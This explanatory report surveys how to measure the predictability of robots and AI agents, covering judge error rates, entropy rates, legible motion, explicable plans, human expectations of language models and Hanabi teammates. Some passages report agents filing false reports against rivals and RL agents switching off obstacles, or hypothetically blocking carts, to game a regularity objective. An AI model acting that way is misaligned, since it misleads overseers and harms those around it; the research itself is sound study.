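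An assessor who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating two rates from a calibration sample with known answers. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of innocent actions that it clears. Then:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

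If a judge catches 90% of violations and clears 95% of innocent actions, it will flag Robot D at 13.5% of crossings and Robot A, which commits no violations, at 5%. The formula converts these flag rates back to the true violation rates of 10% and 0%.

The correction matters most when violations are rare. If a robot fails to yield once in 1,000 crossings, the same judge will flag about 5% of crossings, which is about fifty times the true rate, and nearly all of those flags will be false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes this point in general form. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a judge that misses most defects flags nothing in a batch. When that happens, no formula can recover the true rate from the judge's output.

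Complaints from other agents can be unreliable evidence, though they may take less work to collect than a judge's assessments. Ye and Steinhardt's agents could report one another, and under the simplest scheme any report removed its target. In the advertising and chatbot settings, badly trained agents filed false reports against their rivals, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the lake fishing setting, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because a competitor who overfishes harms everyone.

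The most dependable remedy weighted each report by the reporter's record. An agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. With a penalty factor of 3, its first false report cuts this to 1/3 and its second to 1/6, and each further false report takes more valid reports to offset. This scheme ranked first or second at removing violators while sparing other agents in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and bad actor. An assessor who finds complaints in a log should likewise consider who made them.

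### Measuring regularity

Regularity can be scored without any norm. The assessor gathers the occasions on which the agent's situation was the same and measures how much its behaviour varied, much as evaluators of language-model agents run one task many times. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of an action, and the sum runs over all the actions the agent might take. Entropy is 0 bits if the agent always does the same thing and highest when every action is equally likely.

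Robot C takes each of four lanes with probability 1/4, so its entropy is 2 bits, the same as two fair coin tosses. Robot D yields with probability 0.9 and drives through with probability 0.1, so its entropy is 0.14 + 0.33, or about 0.47 bits. But if the log includes the battery level, the assessor can separate the low-battery crossings from the others. Robot D always does the same thing within each group, so its entropy given the battery level is 0.

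| | Violation rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A** | 0% | 0 bits |
| **Robot B** | 100% | 0 bits |
| **Robot C** | 0% | 2 bits, over its exit lane |
| **Robot D** | 10% | 0 bits if the battery level is known, about 0.47 bits if not |

These figures treat each crossing separately, but behaviour can also have a pattern over time. The entropy rate takes this into account. It is the entropy of the agent's whole path, divided by the number of steps, as the path becomes very long:

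h = lim H(X₀, X₁, …, X_T) / T, as T → ∞

Each X is the agent's state at one step. Suppose Robot D's battery runs low at exactly every tenth crossing. An assessor who looks at single crossings finds 0.47 bits, but the entropy rate is 0, because anyone who has spotted the cycle can predict every crossing. If the low-battery crossings come at random, the rate stays at 0.47. Crutchfield and Feldman's point about missed structure therefore applies to assessors too, who may have to examine long stretches of a log to tell a pattern from chance. A very short log can make an agent look more predictable than it is, since two recorded crossings can never show more than 1 bit, even for Robot C.

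### Training an agent to be regular

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Nothing in the usual reward encourages it to be regular. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, changed this by charging the agent for its entropy rate. Their method, Predictability-Aware RL, has four steps:

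1. **Local entropy.** From a state x, a given policy leads to each possible next state y with some probability. The local entropy is the uncertainty of that one step, l(x) = −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x), summed over y. If the next state depends only on the current one, the entropy rate is the average local entropy of the states the agent visits.
2. **A surrogate.** Local entropy depends on everything the policy might do in a state, so it cannot serve as an ordinary reward for a single action. The researchers replace it with s(x, u) = −Σ P(y | x, u) log P(y | x, u), the uncertainty that remains once the agent has chosen action u.
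3. **A learned model.** The agent doesn't know these probabilities. It trains a neural network to predict the next state and estimates s from the size of the network's errors.
4. **The combined objective.** The agent maximises its expected reward, with later rewards counting for less, minus k times the average surrogate. The number k sets the price of irregularity.

The surrogate ignores randomness in the agent's own choices. Robot C goes exactly where it steers, so its surrogate would be 0 even though its choice of lane has 2 bits of entropy. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy always minimises the surrogate, and that any deterministic policy that does so also minimises the true entropy rate. This guarantee does not cover a policy that still randomises.

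To see what regularity cost, they trained simulated bodies to move forward with different values of k. These are the average rewards when each trained agent ran without random choices:

| | No penalty | k = 0.05 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Walker** | 3,145 | 3,414 | 1,212 |
| **Ant** | 3,014 | 3,185 | 1,218 |
| **HalfCheetah** | 5,192 | 5,116 | 4,463 |

The light penalty lowered the entropy rate of all three agents with almost no loss of reward. Rewards varied so much between runs that the small gains are probably due to chance. The heavy penalty lowered the entropy rate much further, but it reduced reward by about 60% for the Walker and the Ant and by 14% for the HalfCheetah. The paper describes its agents' rewards as "near-optimal", which fits the light penalty much better than the heavy one.

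In a highway simulation, agents with the penalty slowed down and stopped overtaking. Their total reward rose because their drives lasted longer, but they earned less per step.

Making an agent more regular doesn't always worsen its performance. In *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, You, Wang and Liu (2025) penalised the entropy of an agent's sequence of actions, given the states it passed through. On six simulated movement tasks, their agents performed better and coped better with noise than those trained with earlier methods. Walking may be a favourable case, since a good gait is repetitive.

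### Regular and still baffling

An agent can also lower its entropy rate by changing its surroundings. In one of Jarne Ornia and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to cross a room with moving obstacles, which it could switch off for a small loss of reward. Agents trained for regularity consistently switched them off, because the obstacles' movements counted towards the entropy. A warehouse robot with the same objective might break a norm by blocking carts to make their movements easier to predict.

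The score also depends on the predictor. For comparison, the researchers trained an agent with DDPG, a method that produces deterministic policies. On the Ant task, this agent had an entropy rate of 4.14, against −0.70 for an agent trained for regularity. (Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities such as joint angles.) The deterministic agent's score was so high because the researchers estimate the entropy rate from a neural network's prediction errors, and the network predicted this agent's movements poorly.

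A person beside the robot has less information than the network, which receives the robot's full state as numbers at every step. The predictor by You and colleagues also sees the state that follows an action when it guesses what the action was. That is a reasonable way to measure how simple a sequence of actions is, but a person beside the robot cannot see the next state in advance.

For the same reason, an assessor with a complete log can easily overrate an agent's predictability. If the log includes the battery level, Robot D scores 0 bits, the same as Robot A, but the driver still cannot tell whether it will stop. The Boeing 777's autothrottle would also score 0 bits if the log included its mode, yet three pilots failed to foresee what it would do at San Francisco. The score is fairer if the assessor leaves out whatever the people nearby cannot see. Robot D then scores 0.47 bits.

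Even that figure assumes that the driver knows how often each thing happens. Robot B's entropy is 0 bits however the assessor computes it, but the robot will still surprise a driver on their first shift. To score that surprise, the assessor would need the probability the driver gave to being cut off, which is not in the robot's log.

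## How can predictability to a human teammate be measured?

Surprisal measures how much an event surprises a particular observer:

surprisal = −log₂ q

Here q is the probability the observer assigned to the event that occurred, and surprisal is measured in bits. An event the observer was sure of has a surprisal of 0 bits, and one the observer gave an even chance has 1 bit. Each further halving of q adds another bit.

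Robot D fails to yield at 10% of crossings. A driver who expects that rate gets 3.32 bits of surprise from each failure and 0.15 bits each time the robot yields, which averages 0.47 bits per crossing. A driver who expects failures at only 1% of crossings gets 6.64 bits from each failure and averages about 0.68 bits per crossing.

This average is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ p log₂ q, where p is how often each action really happens and q is the observer's probability for it. It can never be lower than the agent's own entropy, H(p). The excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much surprise comes from the observer's mistaken expectations:

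D(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p) = Σ p log₂ (p / q)

| Driver's expectation of Robot D | Surprisal of each failure | Average per crossing | Part due to divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fails at 10% of crossings** | 3.32 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| **Fails at 1% of crossings** | 6.64 bits | 0.68 bits | 0.21 bits |
| **Fails at 50% of crossings** | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| **Sees a battery light and knows what it means** | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

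Experience or training can remove the divergence, but the other 0.47 bits will remain until the driver gets more information, such as the light, or someone changes the robot. With Robot B, which never yields, a new driver who expects failures at 1% of crossings gets 6.64 bits every time. All of that is divergence, so it disappears as the driver learns. With Robot C, a driver who is 97% sure of the marked lane and gives 1% to each of the others averages about 5 bits, and experience can remove only 3 of them.

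A driver can have low average surprisal and still be unsafe. A driver who expects Robot D to fail half the time is more surprised on average than one who expects it to fail 1% of the time, but will be ready to brake. Surprisal is also the same for a courtesy and a collision that were equally unexpected, so an assessor who cares about accidents should look at failures separately or give them more weight.

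### Reaching for one of two bottles

Roboticists usually build a mathematical model of the observer, because nobody can state a probability for every path a robot arm might take. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) proposed such models for two properties of motion that help people foresee what a robot will do. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect, while legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

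A robot that moves as expected often makes its goal obvious too, as when it reaches for the only object on a table. When several goals are possible, the expected motion may not show which one the robot is pursuing. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting. People expect a diary to be in its owner's everyday handwriting, which may be hard for anyone else to read.

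Their method scores a movement in four steps:

1. **Cost.** The observer expects the robot to move efficiently. A cost function C, such as the length of the path, defines what counts as efficient.
2. **Predictability.** The score is exp(−C), so the cheapest path is the most predictable and the score falls exponentially as the cost rises.
3. **Goal inference.** The observer weighs the possible goals by Bayes' rule: P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal). A path is improbable for a goal if it would be a detour on the way there.
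4. **Legibility.** The score is the probability the observer gives to the true goal, averaged over the movement, with more weight on the early part.

Suppose two bottles stand 20 cm apart on a line 60 cm in front of a robot's hand, which starts midway between them and is going to the one on the right. Suppose also that each extra 5 cm of path makes a movement 2.7 times less likely in the observer's eyes. The hand can go straight to the bottle or swing out to the right first, so that it is 10 cm right of centre a quarter of the way forward and 15 cm right of centre at halfway. The observer's probability that it wants the right-hand bottle is then:

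| | Straight reach | Reach that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| **A quarter of the way forward** | 55% | 70% |
| **Halfway forward** | 65% | 85% |

It is hard to tell from the straight reach which bottle the robot wants, because the first half would also be a reasonable start towards the other bottle. Swinging right would waste effort if the robot wanted the bottle on the left, so the swing is evidence that it wants the one on the right, and makes the rest of the reach less surprising. But the swing adds about 3.4 cm to the path, and an observer who already knew the goal would consider it about half as likely as the straight reach.

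Dragan and Srinivasa tested this on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving point, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person. To measure predictability, they asked some participants to imagine and draw the path they expected, then watch the video and rate from 1 to 7 how well it matched. To measure legibility, they asked others to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. Participants who saw the exaggerated movements tended to identify the goal correctly sooner, and the straight movements matched expectations better by 0.8 points on average, though both effects were small.

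The ratings did not fit the theory for HERB, whose exaggerated reach seemed at least as predictable as its straight one. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, each gave a different answer. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to go around the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. A formula with a single cost function cannot match all of these expectations, so a predictability score that is accurate for one person may be wrong for another.

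In a further experiment with 297 people, exaggerating a moving point's path made its goal easier to predict, but only up to a moderate level. Dragan and Srinivasa then showed 90 people only the first half of some of these movements. People were most confident about the goal when the path was moderately exaggerated. Those who saw the most exaggerated path believed more strongly that the point was heading for neither object. The formula could not represent this belief because it assumes that the observer is choosing between the listed goals.

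### Checking the formulas against people's guesses

Researchers have since proposed many other legibility formulas, usually showing that a movement designed with the new formula is easier to read than one designed without it. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, instead tested ten formulas on the same set of movements. They designed eight movements by hand, in which a robot arm reached for one of three objects, and made videos that stopped after 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each movement. They then asked 640 people online to guess which object the arm was reaching for, and used the share who guessed correctly as the benchmark for the formulas.

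Most of the formulas matched people's ordering of the clips only moderately, with rank correlations of around 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical order. The one clear exception is accurate because it uses people's guesses as an input, so it saves no effort over asking them. Several formulas had negative correlations. They penalise long movements, but the goal was easier to guess in longer clips.

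In a second experiment, with 102 people and a simulated robot, the researchers showed the same two movements from three camera angles. The angle changed how many people guessed correctly, so workers on opposite sides of a robot can draw different conclusions from the same reach. Eight of the ten formulas gave the same score for every angle because they don't take the viewing angle into account.

A robot's reach is harder to predict when the table is crowded. In *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 40 people watched real robot arms reach for one of five well-spaced objects or one of 20 crowded ones. The researchers measured clutter as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the objects' positions and an even spread. The robots used either an established method for legible motion or a new one that steers the hand away from the other objects.

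With both methods, people's guesses were much further from the correct object on the crowded table than on the tidy one. Some of this difference would occur with any movement, because the crowded table had four times as many objects to choose from. Comparing the methods on the same table avoids this problem. They performed about equally well on the tidy table, but the new method was significantly better on the crowded one. A test with a few well-spaced objects may therefore fail to show which of two robots will be easier to read at a real workbench.

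### Plans that people can make sense of

Many surprises come from what a robot chooses to do rather than how it does it. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room and could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may take the least effort, but nobody who asked for a darker room would expect it.

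They propose that a robot should choose the plan that minimises

cost(robot's plan) + α × distance(robot's plan, expected plan)

The expected plan is the one a person would anticipate, and a plan is explicable if people can make sense of it in light of that expectation. The parameter α sets how much extra plan cost is acceptable to stay close to the expected plan. The planning literature still uses this trade-off, and *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines the problem in nearly the same terms.

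The plan a person expects can't be observed directly, so Zhang and colleagues use labels to estimate its distance from the robot's plan. An observer watches the robot act and labels each action with the task it serves, if any. Explicability is the share of actions that the observer can connect to a task. Predictability is roughly the share of moments at which the observer correctly names the next task.

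In one example, a rover has to store a box and inspect two locations. It picks up a box beside the storage area, and the observer expects it to store the box next. Instead it drives towards a location it has to inspect. The observer didn't predict this but can explain it. Then the rover turns back without inspecting anything, which the observer can neither predict nor explain.

Zhang and colleagues tested explicability with a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and costly to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. The cheapest plans avoided lifting heavy blocks, sometimes by making extra moves with light ones that seemed pointless to anyone who didn't know the weights. Thirteen people watched videos of the cheapest plans and of plans chosen to be explicable:

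| | Cheapest plans | Explicable plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Average explicability, from the labels** | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| **Average rating of how comprehensible the plan was, out of 10** | 6.92 | 9.65 |

The confusion arose because the blocks' weights were hidden, much as the battery level is with Robot D. Marking the heavy blocks might therefore have worked as well as changing the plans. In the researchers' rover simulations, making plans easier to anticipate added only about 7% to the average number of steps.

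Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, calculate the distance between plans directly. The simplest of their three formulas compares which actions appear in each plan:

action distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) / (number of actions in either plan)

If a driver expects a robot to approach, stop and cross, and Robot B only approaches and crosses, the plans share two of three actions and the distance is 1/3. This formula ignores order, so a robot that did all three actions but crossed before stopping would have a distance of 0. The other two formulas compare how each action prepares for the next and which situations the robot passes through. Kulkarni and colleagues then fit a statistical model that combines all three distances to match people's labels.

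Where a task has a clear expected procedure, as in a factory, they suggest building the expected plan from the setting's norms or protocols. That is practical, but the formula then measures norm violation rather than surprise. If the expected plan comes from the rule that robots stop, Robot B's distance from that plan will stay at 1/3 even for drivers who have worked with the robot for months and know that it never stops. A measure of surprise needs an expected plan that changes as people learn.

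### What people infer from a right answer

Users of a language model usually care more about whether it will get a task right than about its exact words. They judge this by generalising from what they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this process the human generalization function, which gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after the person has seen its answer to another.

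In one study, researchers showed people a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked whether the first estimate should change. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, which included law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. The researchers therefore collected the data in stages and trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs likely to change people's estimates, so that the next stage could include more of them. They ended up with 18,972 examples.

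People's generalisations were fairly systematic. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. A simple baseline that used only whether the model's first answer was right did so 60% of the time. Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change beliefs.

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to estimate what people would expect of eight language models, and compared these expectations with the models' actual answers. Each answer received a score:

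score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the person's belief that the model will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The number α sets how much mistakes matter. When α is 1, it makes sense to use the model whenever b is above 50%. When α is 99, b should be above 99%. These are the average scores for four of the models, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
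|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| **Llama-2 (70B)** | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| **Alpaca (7B)** | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the most capable of the eight models. It did best when mistakes and successes counted equally but worst at the 99% threshold, where Alpaca, a much smaller model, did best.

A more capable model can do worse in this way because people choose what to use it for. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the easier single-variable kind. A user who tries the first will probably give it only arithmetic, while one who tries the second may conclude that it can do any mathematics and give it single-variable problems too. The second model therefore makes more mistakes in use. Llama-2 (70B) had gaps like this. It correctly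 tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, then failed on a nearly identical puzzle.

However, the reversal in the table is small. At the 99% threshold, almost the whole score comes from questions the model got wrong, so it roughly measures how much people doubted the model, on average, on those questions. The scores imply that people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a slightly over 60% chance of correctly answering questions that the model got wrong. GPT-4's mistakes were only a little harder to foresee than Alpaca's, and it made fewer of them. The more important finding may be that people were overconfident in every model on the questions it got wrong. However, they had seen only one answer from each model, and real users see many.

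More evidence doesn't necessarily correct people's expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. People also overestimated AI agents' performance relative to their own.

### Predicting choices that have no right answer

An agent that spends money or negotiates for someone makes choices that depend on preferences. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested whether people could predict such choices. Participants first made their own decisions about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategic games. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if their prediction was close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

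In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Each participant's predictions also leaned towards that participant's own choices. He and colleagues describe the two errors with one formula:

predicted choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's difference from the average human)

A perfect forecaster would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose that people on average put $50 out of $100 into a risky investment and the AI puts in $80. Someone who would invest $30 themselves, and who has ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.2, would predict that the AI invests $15 + $25 + $6 = $46. That person might let the AI invest for them, expecting it to be nearly as cautious as they are.

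Participants with more experience of AI were no better at predicting GPT-4o. Participants leaned towards their own choices about as much when predicting other people as when predicting GPT-4o, but they predicted people considerably more accurately, presumably because other people are more like them.

Developers have replaced GPT-4o and the models in Vafa and colleagues' study with much more capable ones, so the size of these errors may have changed. According to He and colleagues, newer models may come closer to what people expect on average, but people's tendency to assume that a model will choose as they would themselves is more likely to last, because it doesn't depend on what the model does. If two users with different preferences both make this assumption about the same model, at least one of them is wrong.

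Even an ideal forecaster could not always predict an agent from its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers an observer who has watched an agent in one environment and wants to predict its decisions in another. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Several internal models of the world may fit the same past behaviour but lead to different decisions in new conditions. A driver who has only seen Robot D with a full battery cannot distinguish its yielding behaviour from Robot A's.

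### Asking people, or scoring their forecasts

Asking people how predictable an agent feels is much easier than collecting forecasts. The answers are useful because a driver who feels that a robot is erratic will slow down near it, even if the feeling is wrong. They can also agree with more detailed measures, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where people's overall ratings were consistent with their labels for individual actions.

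People can feel certain and be wrong. The pilot flying Asiana Flight 214 would probably have rated its autothrottle highly predictable. Satisfaction is an even poorer guide. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people using AI agents for the first time generally didn't know what to expect when they sent a request, yet they judged the agents charitably even when tasks failed. Ratings given afterwards can also mislead, because an action often seems obvious once it has happened. Dragan and Srinivasa guarded against this by having people draw the path they expected before they saw the real one.

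Scoring forecasts tests what people actually know. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), participants saw three recordings of an agent moving around a grid and the start of a fourth, then predicted its next five steps. An assessor in the warehouse could do something similar:

1. Show drivers recordings from the cart's position, with only the information they would have at work, and pause each one just before the crossing.
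2. Give them a second or two to state the probability that the robot will yield.
3. Compute the surprisal of what the robot then did, and average it over many crossings.
4. Subtract the robot's entropy, given what the drivers could see. The remainder is the divergence, which shows how far their mental models are from the robot's real behaviour.

Measuring predictability takes longer when failures are rare. A driver who expects Robot D to fail at 1% of crossings scores, on average, 0.21 bits per crossing worse than one who expects 10%. After 20 crossings, that typically adds up to odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of the driver who expects 10%. If the robot failed once in 1,000 crossings and the driver expected once in 10,000, reaching the same odds would take about 2,000 crossings. Assessors can save time by deliberately choosing unusual situations, as Sarter and Woods did with their pilots,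 but the results then do not show how often people are surprised in ordinary work.

A driver who says that a failure is impossible and then sees one gets an infinite surprisal, so assessors may prefer to cap the score or use the squared error of the forecast. Asking the question can also change the answer. Asking a pilot whether the autothrottle will hold the airspeed gives the pilot a reason to check the mode display, and the Asiana crew had no such reason. Mixing in questions about things that never go wrong would make the important ones less conspicuous.

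Ratings and forecasts are most informative when an assessor collects both from the same person. If a driver calls Robot D predictable and gives its failures a 1% chance, that driver needs training. Another driver who calls it erratic and estimates 10% already understands it as well as anyone can from a cart, and so needs a battery light rather than training.

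## How well do people work with a partner they cannot anticipate?

Surprisal measures how badly a person predicts a partner, but not the effects of bad predictions. A cart driver who guesses wrong about Robot C's exit lane may lose a second or no time at all. To measure these effects, researchers pair people with partners that are harder or easier to anticipate and compare the results. Most record the team's speed or score. Many also ask how hard people had to work, how safe they felt and whether they liked the partner, and the answers often conflict.

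### Making tea with a robot

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. In the researchers' test order, the possible cups stood close together and far from the robot, so its goal was hard to guess.

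Each person worked with the robot moving in three ways:

- **Functional motion** reached the cup without hitting anything. The planner pieced the path together from randomly sampled arm positions, so the arm twisted about and could seem to be heading for the wrong cup.
- **Predictable motion** went efficiently to the cup, as people expect when they know the goal.
- **Legible motion** swung out to one side to show early on which cup the robot wanted.

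All the movements took the same amount of time. People identified the cup 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster with legible motion. They were slowest by far with functional motion.

Much of that gain disappeared before the order was complete. With legible motion, some people guessed the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check, which slowed them down as they gathered the ingredients. The remaining difference in total time between legible and predictable motion could be due to chance. The whole job took significantly longer with functional motion than with predictable motion, but this was close to a worst case because the researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and used the least legible one.

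One man noticed that the robot took the cups in the same order every round. When it used functional motion, he named the right cup almost immediately. The arm moved as strangely as before, but he no longer needed its movements to tell which cup it would take. One person is weak evidence, but his result suggests that the others lost time because they didn't know the robot's goal, and that an odd path causes little delay when the goal is known.

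People in the tea task tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the direct one, and some called it "natural" or "efficient." The researchers then asked 16 people online, who were not doing the task, to think about how the robot would move and pick the video that matched. They chose the direct motion about 70% of the time. The predictability ratings in the tea task had apparently reflected how easy the robot was to work with. This could happen in any survey that asks people how predictable their partner was.

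### Can people learn to expect an odd movement?

A company could let its workers get used to a robot's strange movements instead of changing them. To test how much familiarity helps, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, showed people examples of a robot's movements and measured how accurately they could predict its other movements. Some of the movements were natural, meaning that people could predict them without practice. Others were unnatural, and *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) describes these as designed to seem counterintuitive and artificial.

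Seeing examples significantly improved people's predictions, but the amount of improvement depended on how natural the motion was. Some unnatural movements were still hard to predict even for people who had seen more than twice as many examples, which suggests that the benefit levels off.

An arm's path is harder to learn than a simple habit like Robot B's, because it has many more details and a person who sees only examples has to find the pattern behind them. Unconventional behaviour can therefore become more predictable with exposure but still be less predictable than conventional behaviour. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that designers should combine familiarization with methods that produce suitable motion from the start.

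### An arm that shows what it has inferred

Sometimes a person has to guess what a machine has inferred about them. For example, people with motor impairments can steer a robot arm with a joystick while software infers which object they want and helps move the arm towards it, usually along the shortest path. If a cup and a tissue lie in nearly the same direction, the user can't tell which one the software has selected, so they keep steering in case it is wrong.

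Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, made the arm's help reveal the inferred object. At each moment, their software picks the movement with the highest value of

λ × legibility + progress towards the inferred object

where

legibility = log P(movement | inferred object) − log P(movement | most likely alternative)

Each P is the probability that a user who wanted that object would make the movement. Legibility is zero when the movement suits two objects equally well and rises as the movement favours the inferred object. The number λ sets how much legibility counts. The user's commands start with a 60% weight, which can fall to 20% when the software is confident and the arm is close to the object. If the user lets go of the joystick, the arm completes the task alone.

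Twenty people tried a simulated version with two objects. The researchers paused it halfway and asked which object the software had inferred. They collected ratings from separate runs:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named the inferred object correctly** | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| **How intuitive the robot was, out of 10** | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| **How well they collaborated, out of 10** | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

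With only two objects to choose from, people who saw the shortest path did little better than guessing. The highest setting was the most intuitive, but it didn't improve collaboration further, and some participants found it too assertive.

In a test with a real robot arm and 15 people, legible help reduced joystick input by 27% but lengthened the average reach from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. People rated the collaboration at 8.2 instead of 5.3, so they evidently didn't mind the slower reach. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the software is confident and wrong. An arm that clearly heads for the wrong object would alert the user sooner, but the user would also have less authority to correct it.

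### Why two excellent players can fail together

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Two players try to build five coloured piles, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Hints are limited, and three wrongly played cards end the game.

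Because hints are scarce, players read more into them than they literally convey. If someone points out a single red card, an experienced partner will probably take it as advice to play that card. This is a convention in Lewis's sense, and others would work equally well. The same hint could mean "discard your oldest card" if both players understood it that way.

Engineers often train an agent by self-play, where it plays with copies of itself. If the agent starts to give red hints slightly more often when its partner should discard, and its copy starts to discard slightly more often after red hints, the pair scores better. Training then strengthens both habits until a red hint reliably means "discard." It doesn't reward the agent for choosing a code that outsiders would understand. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*,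 points out that self-play trains an agent to work with an identical copy of itself rather than with a person.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collected published scores for agents that play Hanabi. SAD is an agent trained by self-play, and one version also learned to predict which of its cards were playable. Other-Play builds on the same approach but trains the agent to work with partners who have made different arbitrary choices, such as what each colour means.

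| Average score out of 25 | With a copy of itself | With other agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 24.0 | 3.0 | not listed |
| **SAD with card prediction** | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| **Other-Play** | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The scores come from experiments with different conditions, so small differences mean little, but the fall from 24 to 3 is large. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reported the same effect in learning agents from separate training runs, which scored only slightly above zero when paired. Each agent played well by its own conventions but couldn't interpret the other's.

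More varied training sometimes helps. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained agents with rule-based partners inspired by human play. Most of the agents played well only with the partners they had trained with, but training with one particular partner produced a much more adaptable agent. Even Other-Play can retain private conventions. According to Siu and colleagues, some versions use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card, which a person would need many games to work out.

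### The same score, but a disliked partner

Siu and colleagues then had 29 adults play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, an agent with hand-written rules. The players didn't know which was which. The researchers found no significant difference in score, but players clearly preferred SmartBot, which they trusted more, understood better and thought was the better player. The researchers had expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that players found the learned agent unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

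Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, but all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Over three games with each agent, they totaled 57, 68 and 70 points with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that this knowledge is useless with a partner who ignores the usual conventions. They also note that experience was significantly correlated with score only in SmartBot games. But the two correlations, 0.25 and 0.19, barely differ, so the ratings are better evidence for their explanation than the scores are.

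In a larger experiment, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people each play with two of eight agents and rate them on teamwork, including whether they were predictable. Some of the highest ratings went to learned agents called Off-Belief agents. The simplest of these assumes no conventions and bases its moves only on what the game reveals, so a person can make sense of its hints without knowing a private code. Each higher level assumes that its partner plays at the level below. The high ratings suggest that players had objected to Other-Play's conventions rather than to the fact that it was a learned agent.

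The larger experiment also weakens the earlier result, because participants gave SmartBot and Other-Play similar teamwork ratings. Siu and colleagues regard this as broadly consistent with their first study, though participants in that study clearly preferred SmartBot. The first group included many experienced players, who had disliked Other-Play most, so a difference in experience could explain the change.

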